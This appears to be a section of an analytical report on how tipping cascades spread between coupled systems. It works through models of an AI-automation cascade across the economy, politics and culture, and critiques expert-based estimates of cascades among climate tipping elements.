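Their equation has the same form as the one in the worked example, so their numbers can be converted to its scale. They raised upstream pressure to twice its threshold and put no separate pressure on the downstream system. A cascade then needed a coupling strength equivalent to d ≈ 0.34. In a narrow range just above that value, the downstream system tips only after the upstream one has settled. With stronger coupling the two transitions overlap, and with very strong coupling the downstream system tips first.

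The downstream system can finish first because it can pass its threshold before the upstream change is complete. In the example with political pressure at 0.25, the institutions pass their threshold when x₁ reaches 0.35, a little over halfway through the economy's jump. If politics reacted much faster than the economy, it would reach its new state while labour leverage was still falling. With very strong coupling, or when the downstream system is already near its threshold, it can even tip first, as politics did in the earlier case at 0.35. Ritchie and colleagues warn against inferring the cause from the order of events.

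When the link between two systems lasts, their relative speed affects the order and overlap of their transitions, but not whether the downstream system tips. The researchers found the same minimum coupling for a cascade at every relative speed (ε), so a slow downstream system has more time before it tips but is not protected from tipping. They expect a weak return link to leave the classification largely unchanged and a strong one to produce richer behaviour, including oscillations, but they tested neither case.

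### When a system can pass its threshold and return

When the upstream system's push is temporary, speed can decide whether the downstream system tips. The downstream system may pass its threshold and start to tip, then recover once the push fades. Modellers call this a safe overshoot. For a single system to recover from a small, slow overshoot, the height of the overshoot times the square of its duration must stay below a limit, so an overshoot that lasts twice as long can be only a quarter as high.

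Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, derived the corresponding rule for a slow system that acts on a fast one. In the simplest version, the link depends on how fast the upstream system is changing. Its strength is γ, and ε again gives the ratio of timescales. For an upstream system that passes slowly through a fold, the push peaks at 4γε. If b is the push at which the downstream system tips, an overshoot occurs when

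4γε > b

and it is safe, to a first approximation, when

(F/4)(4γε − b) / √(6γε³) < 1

where F describes how sharply the downstream system behaves near its fold. The upstream system's speed enters both conditions. A faster change pushes harder, but for a shorter time.

One of their test systems has b = 0.2 and F = 2. For a link of strength 0.8, the formulas give no overshoot at ε = 0.05, a safe overshoot at ε = 0.1 and an unsafe one at ε = 0.2, so each doubling of the upstream system's speed moves the link into a worse category. The approximation is most accurate when ε is small, so the result at ε = 0.2 is less reliable.

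Their Greenland example has the same pattern. Meltwater reaches the Atlantic at a rate that depends on how fast the ice is shrinking, so the push on the overturning circulation ends when the melting does. At their estimated coupling strength, an ice sheet collapse that takes longer than about 2,355 years never pushes the circulation past its threshold. If the collapse takes between about 1,810 and 2,355 years, the circulation passes its threshold but recovers. If it is faster still, the circulation collapses too. Sinet and colleagues' estimates for the present put the pair well inside the region where the circulation never passes its threshold. These results come from a conceptual model, and the formula can fail even there. In their other example, where the circulation affects the Amazon rainforest, the formula overestimated the safe region because the push rose and fell unevenly.

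Automation could damage a political system through the speed of the change or through the state it leads to. Layoffs that outpace people's ability to find new work could destabilise a country for some years before the instability subsides. This would be a link of the meltwater type, and a slow enough transition would remove the danger, however strong the link. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a government that permanently stops needing its citizens' work. That push on the political system doesn't fade when the transition ends, so slowing the transition only delays when the system crosses its threshold. Arguments for slowing automation often appeal to both concerns, but in the model slowing prevents only the damage caused by speed.

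### If markets take months, laws years and norms decades

One unit of time in the worked example is roughly how long a system under no other strain takes to recover from most of a small disturbance. Suppose this is a month for the economy, a year for politics and a decade for culture. These speeds are assumptions, and there are exceptions. A coup can change the law overnight, and some attitudes shift within a few years. The speeds describe how quickly each domain reacts, not how quickly AI spreads. Firms might need ten years to automate an industry even if wages respond to each step within months.

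At these speeds, lock-in takes years. With political pressure at 0.25, the institutions start to tip when the economy does, but they need nearly five years to pass the point (about x₂ = −0.27) beyond which they would complete the change even if labour leverage returned. Restoring the economy within those years also saves the political system, and it takes a smaller reduction in c₁, to between −0.41 and −0.46 instead of −0.60. Hastings and colleagues describe the same opportunity in ecology, where quick action could rescue a coral system that has, in effect, already tipped. But institutions two years into this process would still look mostly intact, so the case for an expensive rescue would be weak during the period when a smaller reduction in c₁ would be enough.

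A stabilising link has to act within the same window. Political organisation that builds over two or three years could stop the institutions from tipping. A change in norms that takes decades would come too late, though it could still make recovery easier.

Hopping becomes very slow. In the earlier example, the hop left the culture less than 0.01 past its threshold. Tipping is slow that close to the threshold, so the culture would need about 20 of its own time units, or about two centuries, to tip. In that time, a society would have many chances to reverse the change, and other events would probably intervene. At these speeds, a hop from the economy to culture is less worrying than the model alone suggests, unless norms change much faster than assumed.

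The order of events is informative only when a cascade runs from faster systems to slower ones. A cascade from the economy to politics to culture slows down at each step. If influence ran only that way, a political breakdown could not begin and end while the economy was still tipping, so a record of that pattern would count against either the assumed speeds or the assumed direction. A cascade from culture to politics to the economy speeds up at each step. A slow shift in norms could tip the law partway through, and the new law could be in place decades before the norms had settled. Dating each change by its completion would then put the law before the norms, as it would if the law had changed the norms.

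The safe-overshoot criterion applies only to the accelerating direction, such as a decades-long shift in norms that strains the law while it lasts. For a market shock that hits slower political institutions, the nearest result is Ritchie and colleagues' finding that a slow downstream system avoids tipping more easily when the push is temporary. A crash that markets absorb within months could therefore push a political system past its threshold without tipping it. But if automation takes ten years, the strain lasts much longer than politics needs to react, and the institutions' slowness would no longer protect them.

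## How the pattern of links changes the odds of a cascade

Kulveit and colleagues describe influence in all six directions between the economy, politics and culture, but the examples so far have used only one or two of these links at a time. Those examples also held the pressure on every system fixed, which made each outcome certain. Nobody knows how close a real political system or culture is to its threshold, so it is more useful to calculate the cascade probability, the chance that the first system to tip leads others to tip.

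### Three domains by hand

The following calculation is this report's own illustration and uses no measured values. It assumes that the economy has just tipped. The margins of politics and culture are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each link from a tipped domain reduces the margin of the domain it points to by w = 0.3, while links from untipped domains have no effect. A domain tips when it has no margin left.

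In a chain, the economy acts on politics and politics acts on culture. Politics tips if its margin is below 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3. If politics tips, culture tips with the same probability, so the chance that all three domains tip is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

In a fork, the economy acts directly on politics and culture, which don't affect each other. Both margins have to be below 0.3, so the chance is again 0.09.

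If the fork also has a link from politics to culture, politics still tips with probability 0.3. When it does, the economy and politics each reduce culture's margin by 0.3. Culture tips if its margin was below 0.6, so the chance of a full cascade is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

If culture also acts on politics, the chance that everything tips is 0.27. This can happen in three ways, which don't overlap and have a probability of 0.09 each. Both margins may be below 0.3, so that the economy tips both domains by itself. The margin for politics may be below 0.3 and the margin for culture between 0.3 and 0.6, so that politics tips first and then tips culture. Or the margins may be the other way around, so that culture tips first and then tips politics.

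Each route contributes w², so the four patterns give cascade probabilities of w², w², 2w² and 3w² as long as w is at most 0.5. Doubling the strength of the links quadruples each probability, whereas going from the chain to the most connected pattern only triples it. Even if we knew exactly which links exist, knowing their strength only to within a factor of two would leave the cascade probability uncertain by a factor of four.

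This is a small case of the linear threshold model. *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) used models of this kind to study how ideas and products spread by word of mouth. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the random thresholds stand for a lack of knowledge about how easy each person is to influence. The margins here have the same role, so a figure of 0.27 expresses ignorance about two margins in a single society. It doesn't mean that 27 societies in 100 would collapse.

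### More links or more coupling

The most connected pattern has four links and the chain has two, so its total coupling is twice as large (1.2 instead of 0.6). To separate the effect of the pattern from that of total coupling, the last three columns of the table show results with a fixed total of 0.6 divided equally among the links.

| Links | All three tip, w = 0.3 | At least one more tips, w = 0.3 | w if the total is 0.6 | All three tip, total 0.6 | At least one more tips, total 0.6 |
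|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Fork | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Fork, plus politics to culture | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Fork, plus links both ways between politics and culture | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.0675 | 0.28 |

When total coupling is held fixed, adding links makes a full cascade slightly less likely, so the rise from 0.09 to 0.27 came from the added coupling rather than the higher density of links.

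Dividing the total coupling unequally among these four links doesn't change this. If a and b are the strengths of the economy's links to politics and culture, p is the strength of the link from politics to culture, and q is the strength of the link back, then the chance that all three tip is ab + ap + bq, which is at most (a + q)(b + p). The two factors add up to 0.6, so their product is at most 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

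The chance of at least one further tipping depends only on the links that leave the economy, because the other links matter only after a second domain has tipped. The fork puts all its coupling in those links and has the highest chance, 0.51. It also has the largest average cascade when total coupling is fixed, with 0.60 further domains tipping, compared with 0.39 in the chain. The chain and the fork are equally likely to tip every domain, but the fork is much more likely to tip at least one beyond the economy.

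All of this assumes the economy tips first. Hastings and colleagues note that whether a cascade occurs on a network can depend on which system starts it. If culture tips first in the chain, neither of the other domains follows. If each domain is equally likely to tip first, the chain's figure falls from 0.09 to 0.03. A ring in which the economy acts on politics, politics on culture and culture on the economy, with 0.2 on each link, has the same total coupling but gives 0.04 whichever domain tips first. With all six of Kulveit and colleagues' links at 0.3, the figure is 0.27 from any starting point. Once the economy has tipped, the links back into it add nothing to the spread, although they can make the economy harder to restore.

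The results also depend on the assumption that every margin between 0 and 1 is equally likely. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) describes a population of agents who adopt a behaviour when weighted pressure from their peers passes a personal threshold. Everyone may end up adopting it even if the average threshold is high, provided that enough agents have low thresholds to start the process and enough have moderate ones to sustain it. The three domains behave in the same way. If both margins lie between 0.4 and 0.6, their average is still 0.5, but nothing in the table tips, because no single link from the economy is strong enough to start the cascade.

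The shape of the distribution can reverse the finding about density. Suppose politics has a margin of 0.10, culture has a margin of 0.35, and the total coupling is 0.6. In the chain and the fork, which have two links of 0.3, politics tips but culture survives because it loses only 0.3. With three links of 0.2, politics tips and culture loses 0.4, so both tip. With four links of 0.15, culture loses 0.3 and survives. The three-link pattern is the most dangerous here because its links are strong enough to start the cascade and it has a second route into culture.

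### When both margins are narrow together

The calculation also assumes that the margins in politics and culture are independent. At the other extreme, the two margins are identical. At w = 0.3, the economy's tipping then brings down both domains if their shared margin is below 0.3 and neither if it is above, so all four patterns give 0.30.

For the chain and the fork, this is a larger increase than adding both of the extra links, which raised the figure from 0.09 to 0.27. A partial correlation also raises the odds. If there were a 43% chance that the margins were identical and they were otherwise independent, the fork would reach 0.18, the same as with a new link between politics and culture.

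Identical margins also rule out outcomes in which only one more domain tips. In the fork, the chance that at least one more domain tips falls from 0.51 to 0.30, while the chance that both do rises from 0.09 to 0.30. The average number of additional domains that tip stays at 0.60. Cutting the links between politics and culture would not help in any pattern where the economy acts on both directly.

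Correlation could come from a common driver, such as AI systems that replace workers, officials and writers over the same years. The driver only has to weaken both domains enough that they are close to tipping when the economy collapses.

A driver that adds the same pressure to two domains can correlate our estimates of their margins, even if the margins themselves differ. Suppose nobody is sure how much pressure AI has added to either politics or culture. If the true amount is higher than expected, both margins are narrower than expected. Multiplying two separately estimated probabilities, which is how the 0.09 was calculated, would then understate the chance of a full cascade. Climate modellers have a related difficulty with uncertain thresholds and link strengths, which they handle by running a model many times with different values.

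### Cascades among a hundred elements

Krönke and colleagues studied much larger networks, using the continuous equation rather than fixed pushes. Each of their elements follows

dx/dt = −4(x − 0.5)³ + (x − 0.5) + r + d × (sum of the states of the elements that act on it)

where r is the element's own pressure. An isolated element with no pressure rests at 0 before it tips and at 1 afterwards. This is the equation from the earlier worked examples on a different scale, with pressures and coupling strengths half as large.

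For most of their experiments, they generated 100 different networks of 100 elements for each combination of settings. In each network, they raised the pressure on one randomly chosen element in steps of 0.01 until something tipped, with no outside pressure on the other elements. They then calculated how many elements had tipped as a share of those the chosen element could reach through directed links.

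With a single link, the second element tips when d exceeds 0.183. Wunderling, Stumpf and colleagues (2020) explain this threshold in *How motifs condition critical thresholds for tipping cascades in complex networks*. An element tips at a pressure of about 0.193, and its state just after tipping is about 1.05, so d must be at least 0.193/1.05. The exact algebra gives 0.179, half of the 0.357 in the earlier example. The stopping rule probably accounts for the difference between 0.179 and 0.183. Both sets of simulations treated an element as settled once its state was changing by less than 0.005 per unit of time, so they would have counted an element moving slowly past its ghost as untipped.

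Krönke and colleagues found that cascades began at coupling strengths below 0.183, which would be the threshold for spreading if only single links mattered. They also found that smaller networks were more vulnerable than larger ones with the same average number of links per element. They suspected that small patterns of links were the cause, since these are relatively more common in a small network.

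One of these patterns is the feed-forward loop, in which one element acts on another both directly and through a third. It is the fork with an added link from politics, the middle element, to culture, the target. Wunderling and colleagues found that the loop lowers the critical coupling for the target by 11%, from 0.183 to 0.162. At a coupling of 0.162, the tipped element adds about 0.175 to the pressure on each of the others, which is not enough to tip either. But it also raises the middle element's state from 0 to about 0.14, which adds another 0.02 to the pressure on the target and tips it.

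The middle system doesn't tip, but it still passes on a partial push, the same effect that lets a cascade skip a system. The hand calculation omits this effect because it treats an untipped system as passing nothing on.

Feedback between two elements matters less. Wunderling and colleagues tested a loop back to the source and a loop between the target and a neighbour, and each lowered the critical coupling only to about 0.180. Krönke and colleagues likewise found only a weak effect when they varied how many links in a network ran both ways. When they instead varied clustering, which measures how often an element's neighbours are linked to each other, cascades began at much weaker couplings.

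Krönke and colleagues concluded that feed-forward loops were mainly responsible, since clustered networks contain many of them. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of these loops, because the highly clustered networks also had many two-way links. Wunderling and colleagues describe the association between clustering and lower critical coupling as more correlational than causal. The three-element result, where nothing else changes, is better evidence that the loops themselves have an effect.

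In dense networks, the critical strength of each link drops much further. Wunderling and colleagues put it at 0.016 for a fully linked network of 100 elements, 91% below the value for a pair. But each element in that network receives 99 links, with a combined strength of about 1.58, nearly nine times the 0.183 needed through a single link. A given amount of incoming coupling therefore has less effect when it is spread over many links, as in the hand calculation with its fixed total, so the lower critical strength is not evidence that density is dangerous in itself.

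### Why the cascades were tiny or nearly total

Near the critical coupling, almost every cascade in Krönke and colleagues' random networks was either very small or nearly complete. An average size of 0.5 there meant that about half the runs tipped almost everything and the rest almost nothing.

Their design probably explains much of this. All the untipped elements have the same threshold and no outside pressure, so their margins are identical, and a coupling strong enough to tip the first few is usually strong enough to tip the rest. The three-domain calculation gives the same all-or-nothing result when the margins are identical. When the margins are independent and the domains are linked in the most connected pattern, only one of the other two domains tips in 24% of cases. Krönke and colleagues acknowledge that differences between elements, such as in timescale or coupling strength, could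 affect their results.

Some networks produced cascades of intermediate size even with identical margins. In scale-free networks, where a few elements have many links and most have few, large cascades tended to miss the weakly connected elements, which tip only at strong couplings. The researchers also built a network from data on how moisture moves between parts of the Amazon rainforest. It had two tightly linked regions, in the north and the south-west, and its cascades had two typical sizes, which suggested that one region could tip without the whole forest tipping. These cascades began at a coupling of about 0.08, well below the level for random networks with as many links. Wunderling and colleagues counted 2,378 feed-forward loops in a version of this network, compared with about 123 in random networks of the same size. Both groups gave every link the same strength, so their results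 show the effects of how the links are arranged and don't estimate the risk to the real forest.

The arrangement of links also mattered less when there were more of them. Random, small-world and scale-free networks differed clearly at about five links per element, but less so above about 19.

### Effects that need two tipped domains

So far the pushes add up, so if the economy and politics have both tipped, culture receives one push from each. But losing both might affect people differently from the sum of the two losses. In *Effect of higher-order interactions on tipping cascades on complex networks*, Ghosh and Shrimali (2025) added a term for groups of three to Krönke and colleagues' equation. The term multiplies the states of two elements to give an extra push on the third, and it is close to zero unless both of those two have tipped.

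They analysed three elements with links in every direction, which is also the arrangement Kulveit and colleagues describe. The second and third elements tip at a coupling of about 0.15 without the group term, and at about 0.1 with a group term of 0.2. But the group term is weak by itself. Without ordinary links, it has to reach about 1 before the untipped state becomes unstable.

The hand calculation can include such an effect. In the fork with a link from politics to culture, if losing both the economy and politics takes an additional 0.2 off culture's margin, the chance that all three tip rises from 0.18 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the joint loss instead restores 0.2, the chance falls to 0.12. Such a protective effect might occur if people who would put up with losing either their bargaining power or their vote organised when they had lost both. Ghosh and Shrimali found that repulsive group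 interactions can prevent cascades at couplings where the ordinary links would cause them. Measuring two links separately could therefore lead to overestimating or underestimating their combined effect.

### Links that carry pressure away

In the hand calculation, adding a link while leaving the others unchanged never makes a cascade less likely. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found a case where adding a link can make a cascade less likely. They used the sandpile model, where grains of sand fall at random on the nodes of a network. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too. A small share of the sand disappears as it moves between nodes, which keeps the network from filling up.

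Their main simulations used two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Every node had three links within its own network and, with probability p, one link to the other network. They dropped two million grains and counted how often a cascade toppled more than half the nodes in one network.

These large cascades were rarest at p ≈ 0.075, when about 150 links joined the two networks, and were about 70% less common then than when the networks were almost separate. A few links diverted some of the sand from a cascade into the other network, which usually absorbed it. With many links, more of the sand came back, and large cascades from the neighbouring network became more frequent.

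That optimum applies only to one network and one size of cascade. Small cascades, of up to about 50 nodes, were rarest when there were no links between the networks. The largest cascades across both networks kept growing as p increased. Linking a power grid to its neighbour to protect it from the worst blackouts could therefore make the worst blackouts in the whole region larger.

Brummitt and colleagues traced this growth to the same source as the rise from 0.09 to 0.27. A new link raises the capacity of the nodes at both ends, so the system holds more sand for a cascade to release. To test this, they repeated the experiment but removed a link within a network each time they added one between the networks. Total capacity stayed the same, and the largest system-wide cascades no longer grew significantly. They also found that the best level of interconnection differs between two networks of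 unequal capacity. When one network had three internal links per node and the other had four, large cascades were rarest at p ≈ 0.05 in the smaller-capacity network and at p ≈ 0.3 in the larger-capacity one.

The researchers found a similar reduction in large cascades on maps of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes. The model's sand did not follow the laws of electric current, so this is evidence about the shape of the grids more than about actual blackouts. Models of banks that lend to one another show a similar trade-off between sharing losses and spreading them.

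Interconnection can protect a domain only if its links carry pressure away from it. Links do this in the sandpile model, where a node that topples gets rid of its sand and starts again empty. In the tipping equation, however, an economy that has tipped puts pressure on politics without relieving any of its own.

Some social links might do this. For example, paying everyone an income out of taxes on AI profits would move some of the strain from the economy to politics, as in Kulveit and colleagues' argument about rescues that backfire. Whether the rescue works depends on how much pressure the receiving domain can absorb. Suppose the economy is 0.10 past its threshold and the policy shifts 0.15 of pressure to politics. Both domains survive if politics has a margin of 0.30, but with a margin of 0.10, the policy saves the economy and tips politics instead.

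### From many nodes to three domains

The feed-forward loop needs only three elements, so it applies directly to the economy, politics and culture if each follows the tipping equation. The effects of identical margins and of joint losses apply under the same condition. For a society, the corresponding questions are whether the economy acts on culture directly or only through politics, and whether politics and culture have become fragile for the same reason.

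Results about averages over large networks don't transfer to a system of three domains. Three domains have no meaningful average number of links, and the 91% drop in critical coupling came from dozens of untipped neighbours pushing one another towards tipping. The best value of p in the sandpile model has no counterpart either. In that model, most neighbours of an overloaded node had room because the sand was spread over thousands of nodes, whereas an economy that shifts its strain onto politics depends on a single neighbour having room.

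Even the three-domain results may not hold with a fourth domain, such as the armed forces. According to Hastings and colleagues, adding one element to a network can produce a new type of tipping. They say the theory of tipping cascades mostly covers networks whose elements have two stable states, often with only two or three elements and one-way links.

The network results might be more useful within a single domain. A political system consists of courts, parties, agencies, legislatures and local governments, many of which depend on one another. Krönke and colleagues treat the Amazon this way, as a set of forest patches, and interpret a large cascade among the patches as the tipping of the whole forest. On this view, a political system has a threshold because its institutions can bring each other down, and its margin depends on how they are linked. Clustering would then matter a great deal,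 but using the result would require a map of which institutions support which others, with an estimate of how strongly. Partial collapse would also be possible, unlike in a model that gives politics a single margin. For example, if a country's courts and local governments were only loosely tied to its national legislature, they could survive the legislature's collapse, or the legislature could survive theirs.

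## Cascade risk among climate tipping elements

Climate researchers have gone further than the network experiments and assigned each link its own strength and direction, mostly by asking experts. One of their estimates is simple enough to trace from the questionnaire to the final percentage.

It concerns four parts of the climate system: the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, the Amazon rainforest, and the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Climate scientists call such parts tipping elements.

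### What the experts answered

The link strengths originally come from *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009). Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts filled in a computer questionnaire about these four elements and a shift towards a more persistent El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. For each event, they gave a lower and an upper probability that warming up to 2200 would trigger it. An ice sheet can take far longer than that to melt, so an event counted as triggered once the change had begun or become inevitable.

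The lower bound is the most an expert would pay for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, and the upper bound is the least the expert would sell it for. Someone with no idea how likely the event is would answer 0 and 1. A third of the intervals covered at least half of that range, and nine of the 52 experts declined to give any probabilities.

Kriegler and colleagues then asked about links. If an expert learned that element A had already tipped, by what factor would that change their probability for element B? They called the answer the probability ratio:

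PF = P(B, given that A tipped first) / P(B)

If an expert gives the Amazon a 20% chance of tipping, but a 40% chance once the Atlantic circulation has collapsed, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio below 1 means a stabilising link.

Five events make 20 ordered pairs. The researchers counted a pair as linked if at least four experts saw an effect and they outnumbered those who saw none. Twelve pairs met this test, and in seven of them most experts expected the first event to make the second more likely. The published range for each link combines the answers of experts who agreed with the majority about its direction, and every range includes 1, which means no effect. Sceptics could therefore move one end of a range only as far as 1, while a single expert who believed in a very strong link could move the other end a long way.

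Kriegler and colleagues also calculated the probability of triggering at least one of the five events. When they weighted each expert equally, the probability ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 for warming of less than 2 °C above the level of 2000. For warming above 4 °C, the lower bound rose to 0.69. Under weaker assumptions about each expert's reliability, the lower bounds were 0 for the lower warming level and 0.56 for the higher. The experts clearly thought high warming was dangerous, but their answers leave the probability at low warming very uncertain.

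### From ratios to 3.7 million simulations

Wunderling and colleagues turned these ratios into link strengths in their 2021 article in *Earth System Dynamics*. They left El Niño out of the main analysis. According to Carbon Brief's *Exploring the risks of cascading tipping points in a warming world*, El Niño is not a tipping element, but it may pass disturbances from one element to another.

Each element follows the cubic equation from the worked examples, with global warming as the control parameter. The researchers scaled the pressure so that an element without links tips at its threshold temperature. An element with a threshold of 4 °C is therefore under half its critical pressure at 2 °C. A tipped element pushes on its neighbours in proportion to the experts' ratios, and a single coupling factor scales all the links. The ratios suggest which links are stronger, but not how large a push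 any of them gives, so the researchers varied the coupling factor from 0 to 1.

They drew each threshold uniformly at random from a range, in degrees above pre-industrial temperature: 0.8 to 3.2 for Greenland, 0.8 to 5.5 for West Antarctica, 3.5 to 4.5 for the Amazon and 3.5 to 6.0 for the Atlantic circulation. They also drew the link strengths at random. They combined these draws with many levels of warming and coupling and ran each of about 3.7 million simulations until it settled.

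For warming up to 2 °C, at least one element tipped in 61% of the runs. One element tipped in 22%, two in 21%, three in 15% and all four in 3%. Wunderling and colleagues then capped the coupling factor at 0.1 instead of 1.0:

| Result for warming up to 2 °C | Coupling up to 1.0 | Coupling up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing tips | 39% | 39% |
| One element tips | 22% | 56% |
| Two or more tip | 39% | 5% |

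Weaker coupling made the cascades much smaller but didn't make a first tipping any less likely.

### Why the 61% did not move

A short calculation reproduces most of the 61% without using the links. Below 2 °C, only the ice sheets can tip by themselves, because the thresholds for the circulation and the Amazon were at least 3.5 °C in every run. Greenland's threshold is drawn evenly between 0.8 and 3.2 °C, so it is below 2 °C in half of the draws, and warming alone tips the ice sheet in those cases. West Antarctica's threshold is below 2 °C in 1.2/4.7, or about 26%, of draws. If the two draws are independent, at least one ice sheet tips in 1 − 0.50 × 0.74 = 63% of cases.

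So the 61% depends almost entirely on the thresholds assumed for two ice sheets. Changing the strength of the links had no visible effect on it because the links barely act until an element has tipped. Rosser and colleagues (2024) make a related point in the title of their paper, *Polar ice sheets are decisive contributors to uncertainty in climate tipping projections*.

The links affect whether one element's tipping causes another to tip. Suppose the Atlantic circulation has a threshold of 4 °C and Greenland has just tipped at 2 °C. If the loss of the ice adds 0.05 to the pressure on the circulation, its threshold drops to about 3.5 °C and it does not tip. If the loss adds 0.20, the threshold drops to about 1.9 °C and the circulation tips at once. These two values are illustrative, but the range of coupling factors tested was wide enough to include both outcomes.

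The 5% presumably counts only elements that tipped together at the same level of warming, and leaves out ice sheets that tipped separately as the planet warmed. With independent thresholds, both ice sheets would tip by 2 °C in about 13% of draws even if nothing linked them, so a count of every run that ended with two tipped elements could hardly be as low as 5%. The narrower count is the right one for studying cascades, because warming is a common driver of all four elements. But it means that the 22% and 56% in the table don't show how often exactly one element had tipped by the end.

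Applied to the argument about AI, this result implies that whether labour leverage will collapse depends mostly on its own threshold and on how far automation goes. A good estimate of how strongly the economy acts on politics would therefore help little in predicting that collapse, and even a confident forecast of automation would leave it uncertain whether political rights would collapse too.

### Initiators, mediators and followers

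Wunderling and colleagues also examined each element's role in the cascades. The ice sheets were often the initiators, tipping first and setting off other elements. This follows fairly directly from their low thresholds.

The Atlantic circulation was a mediator, an element that passes a cascade on to others. Below 2 °C, every cascade of three or more elements had to include it, because there are only two ice sheets, and the Amazon can't tip alone at that temperature and its only incoming link in this network is from the circulation. The 18% of runs in which three or four elements tipped therefore all depended on the circulation's collapse, and thus on the links that lead into it.

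In the simulations, the Amazon could tip only as a follower below 2 °C of warming, but this result reflects the model's inputs as much as the forest. Warming is the only outside pressure in the model. Kriegler and colleagues had also told their experts to assume that people would clear no more than 20% of the forest. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% to 47% of the forest could face compounding disturbances by 2050, which might trigger abrupt change. A forest already weakened by clearing and fire could tip at a lower temperature than the model allows, whether or not changes in the ocean contributed.

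Overall, the interactions made the network less stable. They lowered the effective thresholds of West Antarctica, the circulation and the Amazon, and stronger coupling lowered them further. Greenland was the exception because the circulation's effect on it is stabilising.

Greenland still started many cascades because most of the protection from a weakening circulation arrives too late. The stabilising link from politics back to the economy couldn't prevent a cascade for the same reason. Suppose Greenland's threshold is 2 °C, the circulation's is 4 °C, and a complete collapse of the circulation would reduce the pressure on Greenland by 0.2. At 2 °C the circulation has weakened only a little, which reduces the pressure by about 0.01 and raises Greenland's threshold by about 0.06 °C.

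### A probability ratio is not a force

Converting the ratios to link strengths is the least certain part of the estimate. A ratio multiplies a probability, while a link in the model adds pressure, and there is no fixed rule for converting one to the other.

The same probability ratio corresponds to different pressures at different temperatures, and at some temperatures no pressure can produce it. With the model's threshold range for the Atlantic circulation, an unlinked circulation has tipped in 20% of draws at 4 °C of warming. To double that share, a link has to lower every threshold by 11%, which takes a pressure of about 0.043. At 3.75 °C the share is 10%, and doubling it takes a pressure of only 0.024. At 5 °C the share is already 60%, so no link can double it. Kriegler and colleagues knew that the ratio depends on the starting probability, but they asked for a single range for all levels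 of warming to keep the questionnaire manageable.

The mismatch is more serious below 2 °C. There the assumed range gives an unlinked circulation no chance of tipping, and multiplying that chance by ten leaves it at zero. If the simulations had used the ratios as the experts gave them, no cascade below 2 °C could have reached the circulation, and the 18% of runs with three or four tipped elements would have disappeared. Those cascades occur only because the model treats the ratios as pressures. Such cascades may still be possible, because meltwater does weaken the circulation by some amount at any temperature, and a pressure is a reasonable way to represent that. But the experts never estimated its size.

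A smaller problem is that the experts used a ratio of 1 to mean no effect, while the model draws link strengths from 1 upwards. A link that an expert considered irrelevant therefore still adds some pressure whenever the coupling factor is above zero, which slightly biases the results towards larger cascades.

The ratios come from experts surveyed in 2005 and 2006, and the estimates for some links relied on very few of them. Only one or two could describe how the Atlantic circulation would affect the Amazon, and Kriegler and colleagues called that description particularly speculative. They also warned that one mechanism linking the ice sheets, in which sea-level rise from one lifts the edges of the other, might need to be reassessed because of a finding published too late for the survey.

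### Independent draws, even ranges and old thresholds

The simulations drew each threshold independently. But if scientists have underestimated how fast the polar regions warm, for example, they have probably placed both ice sheets' thresholds too high. At the extreme, such shared errors have the same effect as the identical margins in the three-domain calculation. With no links between the ice sheets, the chance that at least one tips by 2 °C falls from 63% to 50%, while the chance that both tip doubles from 13% to 26%. Reporting only the chance of "at least one" would therefore make the risk appear to fall and omit the increased chance of losing both.

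The 63% also depends on drawing thresholds evenly from each range, which treats a West Antarctic threshold of 5.4 °C as just as likely as one of 2 °C. If thresholds clustered around the middle of the same ranges, in a symmetric triangular distribution, the figure would fall to 57%. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* tested a similar assumption for Greenland and Arctic summer sea ice. Its main calculation used bell-shaped and skewed distributions for the thresholds, and switching to uniform ones changed the probability of crossing them. The paper concludes that pinning down the lowest plausible threshold and narrowing the range would help most.

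Estimates of the thresholds have changed since 2021. Mongabay's *Five crucial Earth systems near a tipping point* (2025) reports that a major assessment from that year puts the likely tipping points of both ice sheets at around 1.5 °C. If every draw had used exactly that value, at least one element would have tipped in all the runs that reached 2 °C. Lowering only the top of West Antarctica's range, from 5.5 to 3 °C, raises the 63% figure to 77%, although a tenfold change in coupling didn't affect it.

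A later paper, *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*, applies the same general method to the same four elements but lets temperature change over time instead of holding it fixed. For every temperature path, the model runs 11,000 combinations of thresholds, timescales, link strengths and link directions. The paper defines tipping risk as the share of runs in which at least one element tips. This is a sensible measure of danger, but it hardly depended on coupling in the 2021 results, so a high value is not evidence of cascades.

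Wunderling and colleagues would accept much of this. They say they use a conceptual model because detailed Earth system models take too much computing time and still lack some of the processes involved, and they present its results only as hypotheses. That fairly answers the complaint that a ratio isn't a force, since a hypothesis can start from a rough conversion. But the 61% should then be quoted as the share of sampled assumptions under which something tips, not as a 61% chance that 2 °C of warming will tip part of the climate. The pattern behind it, in which low-threshold elements start cascades and a well-connected one passes them on, depends less on the exact numbers.

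### Which links have changed since 2021

Wunderling, von der Heydt and colleagues (2024), in *Climate tipping point interactions and cascades*, reviewed evidence from models, observations and past climates on the links between tipping elements, instead of relying on the old questionnaire. Many of the links appeared to be destabilising, though with large uncertainties. Carbon Brief counts two stabilising links among the 19 in the review.

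The review concludes that cascades "cannot be ruled out" between 1.5 and 2 °C of warming over centuries to millennia, or sooner if warming exceeds 2 °C. Above 2 °C, fast elements such as the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon could take part. The review gives no probability, and its claim is much weaker than the 39% of runs with two or more tipped elements might suggest.

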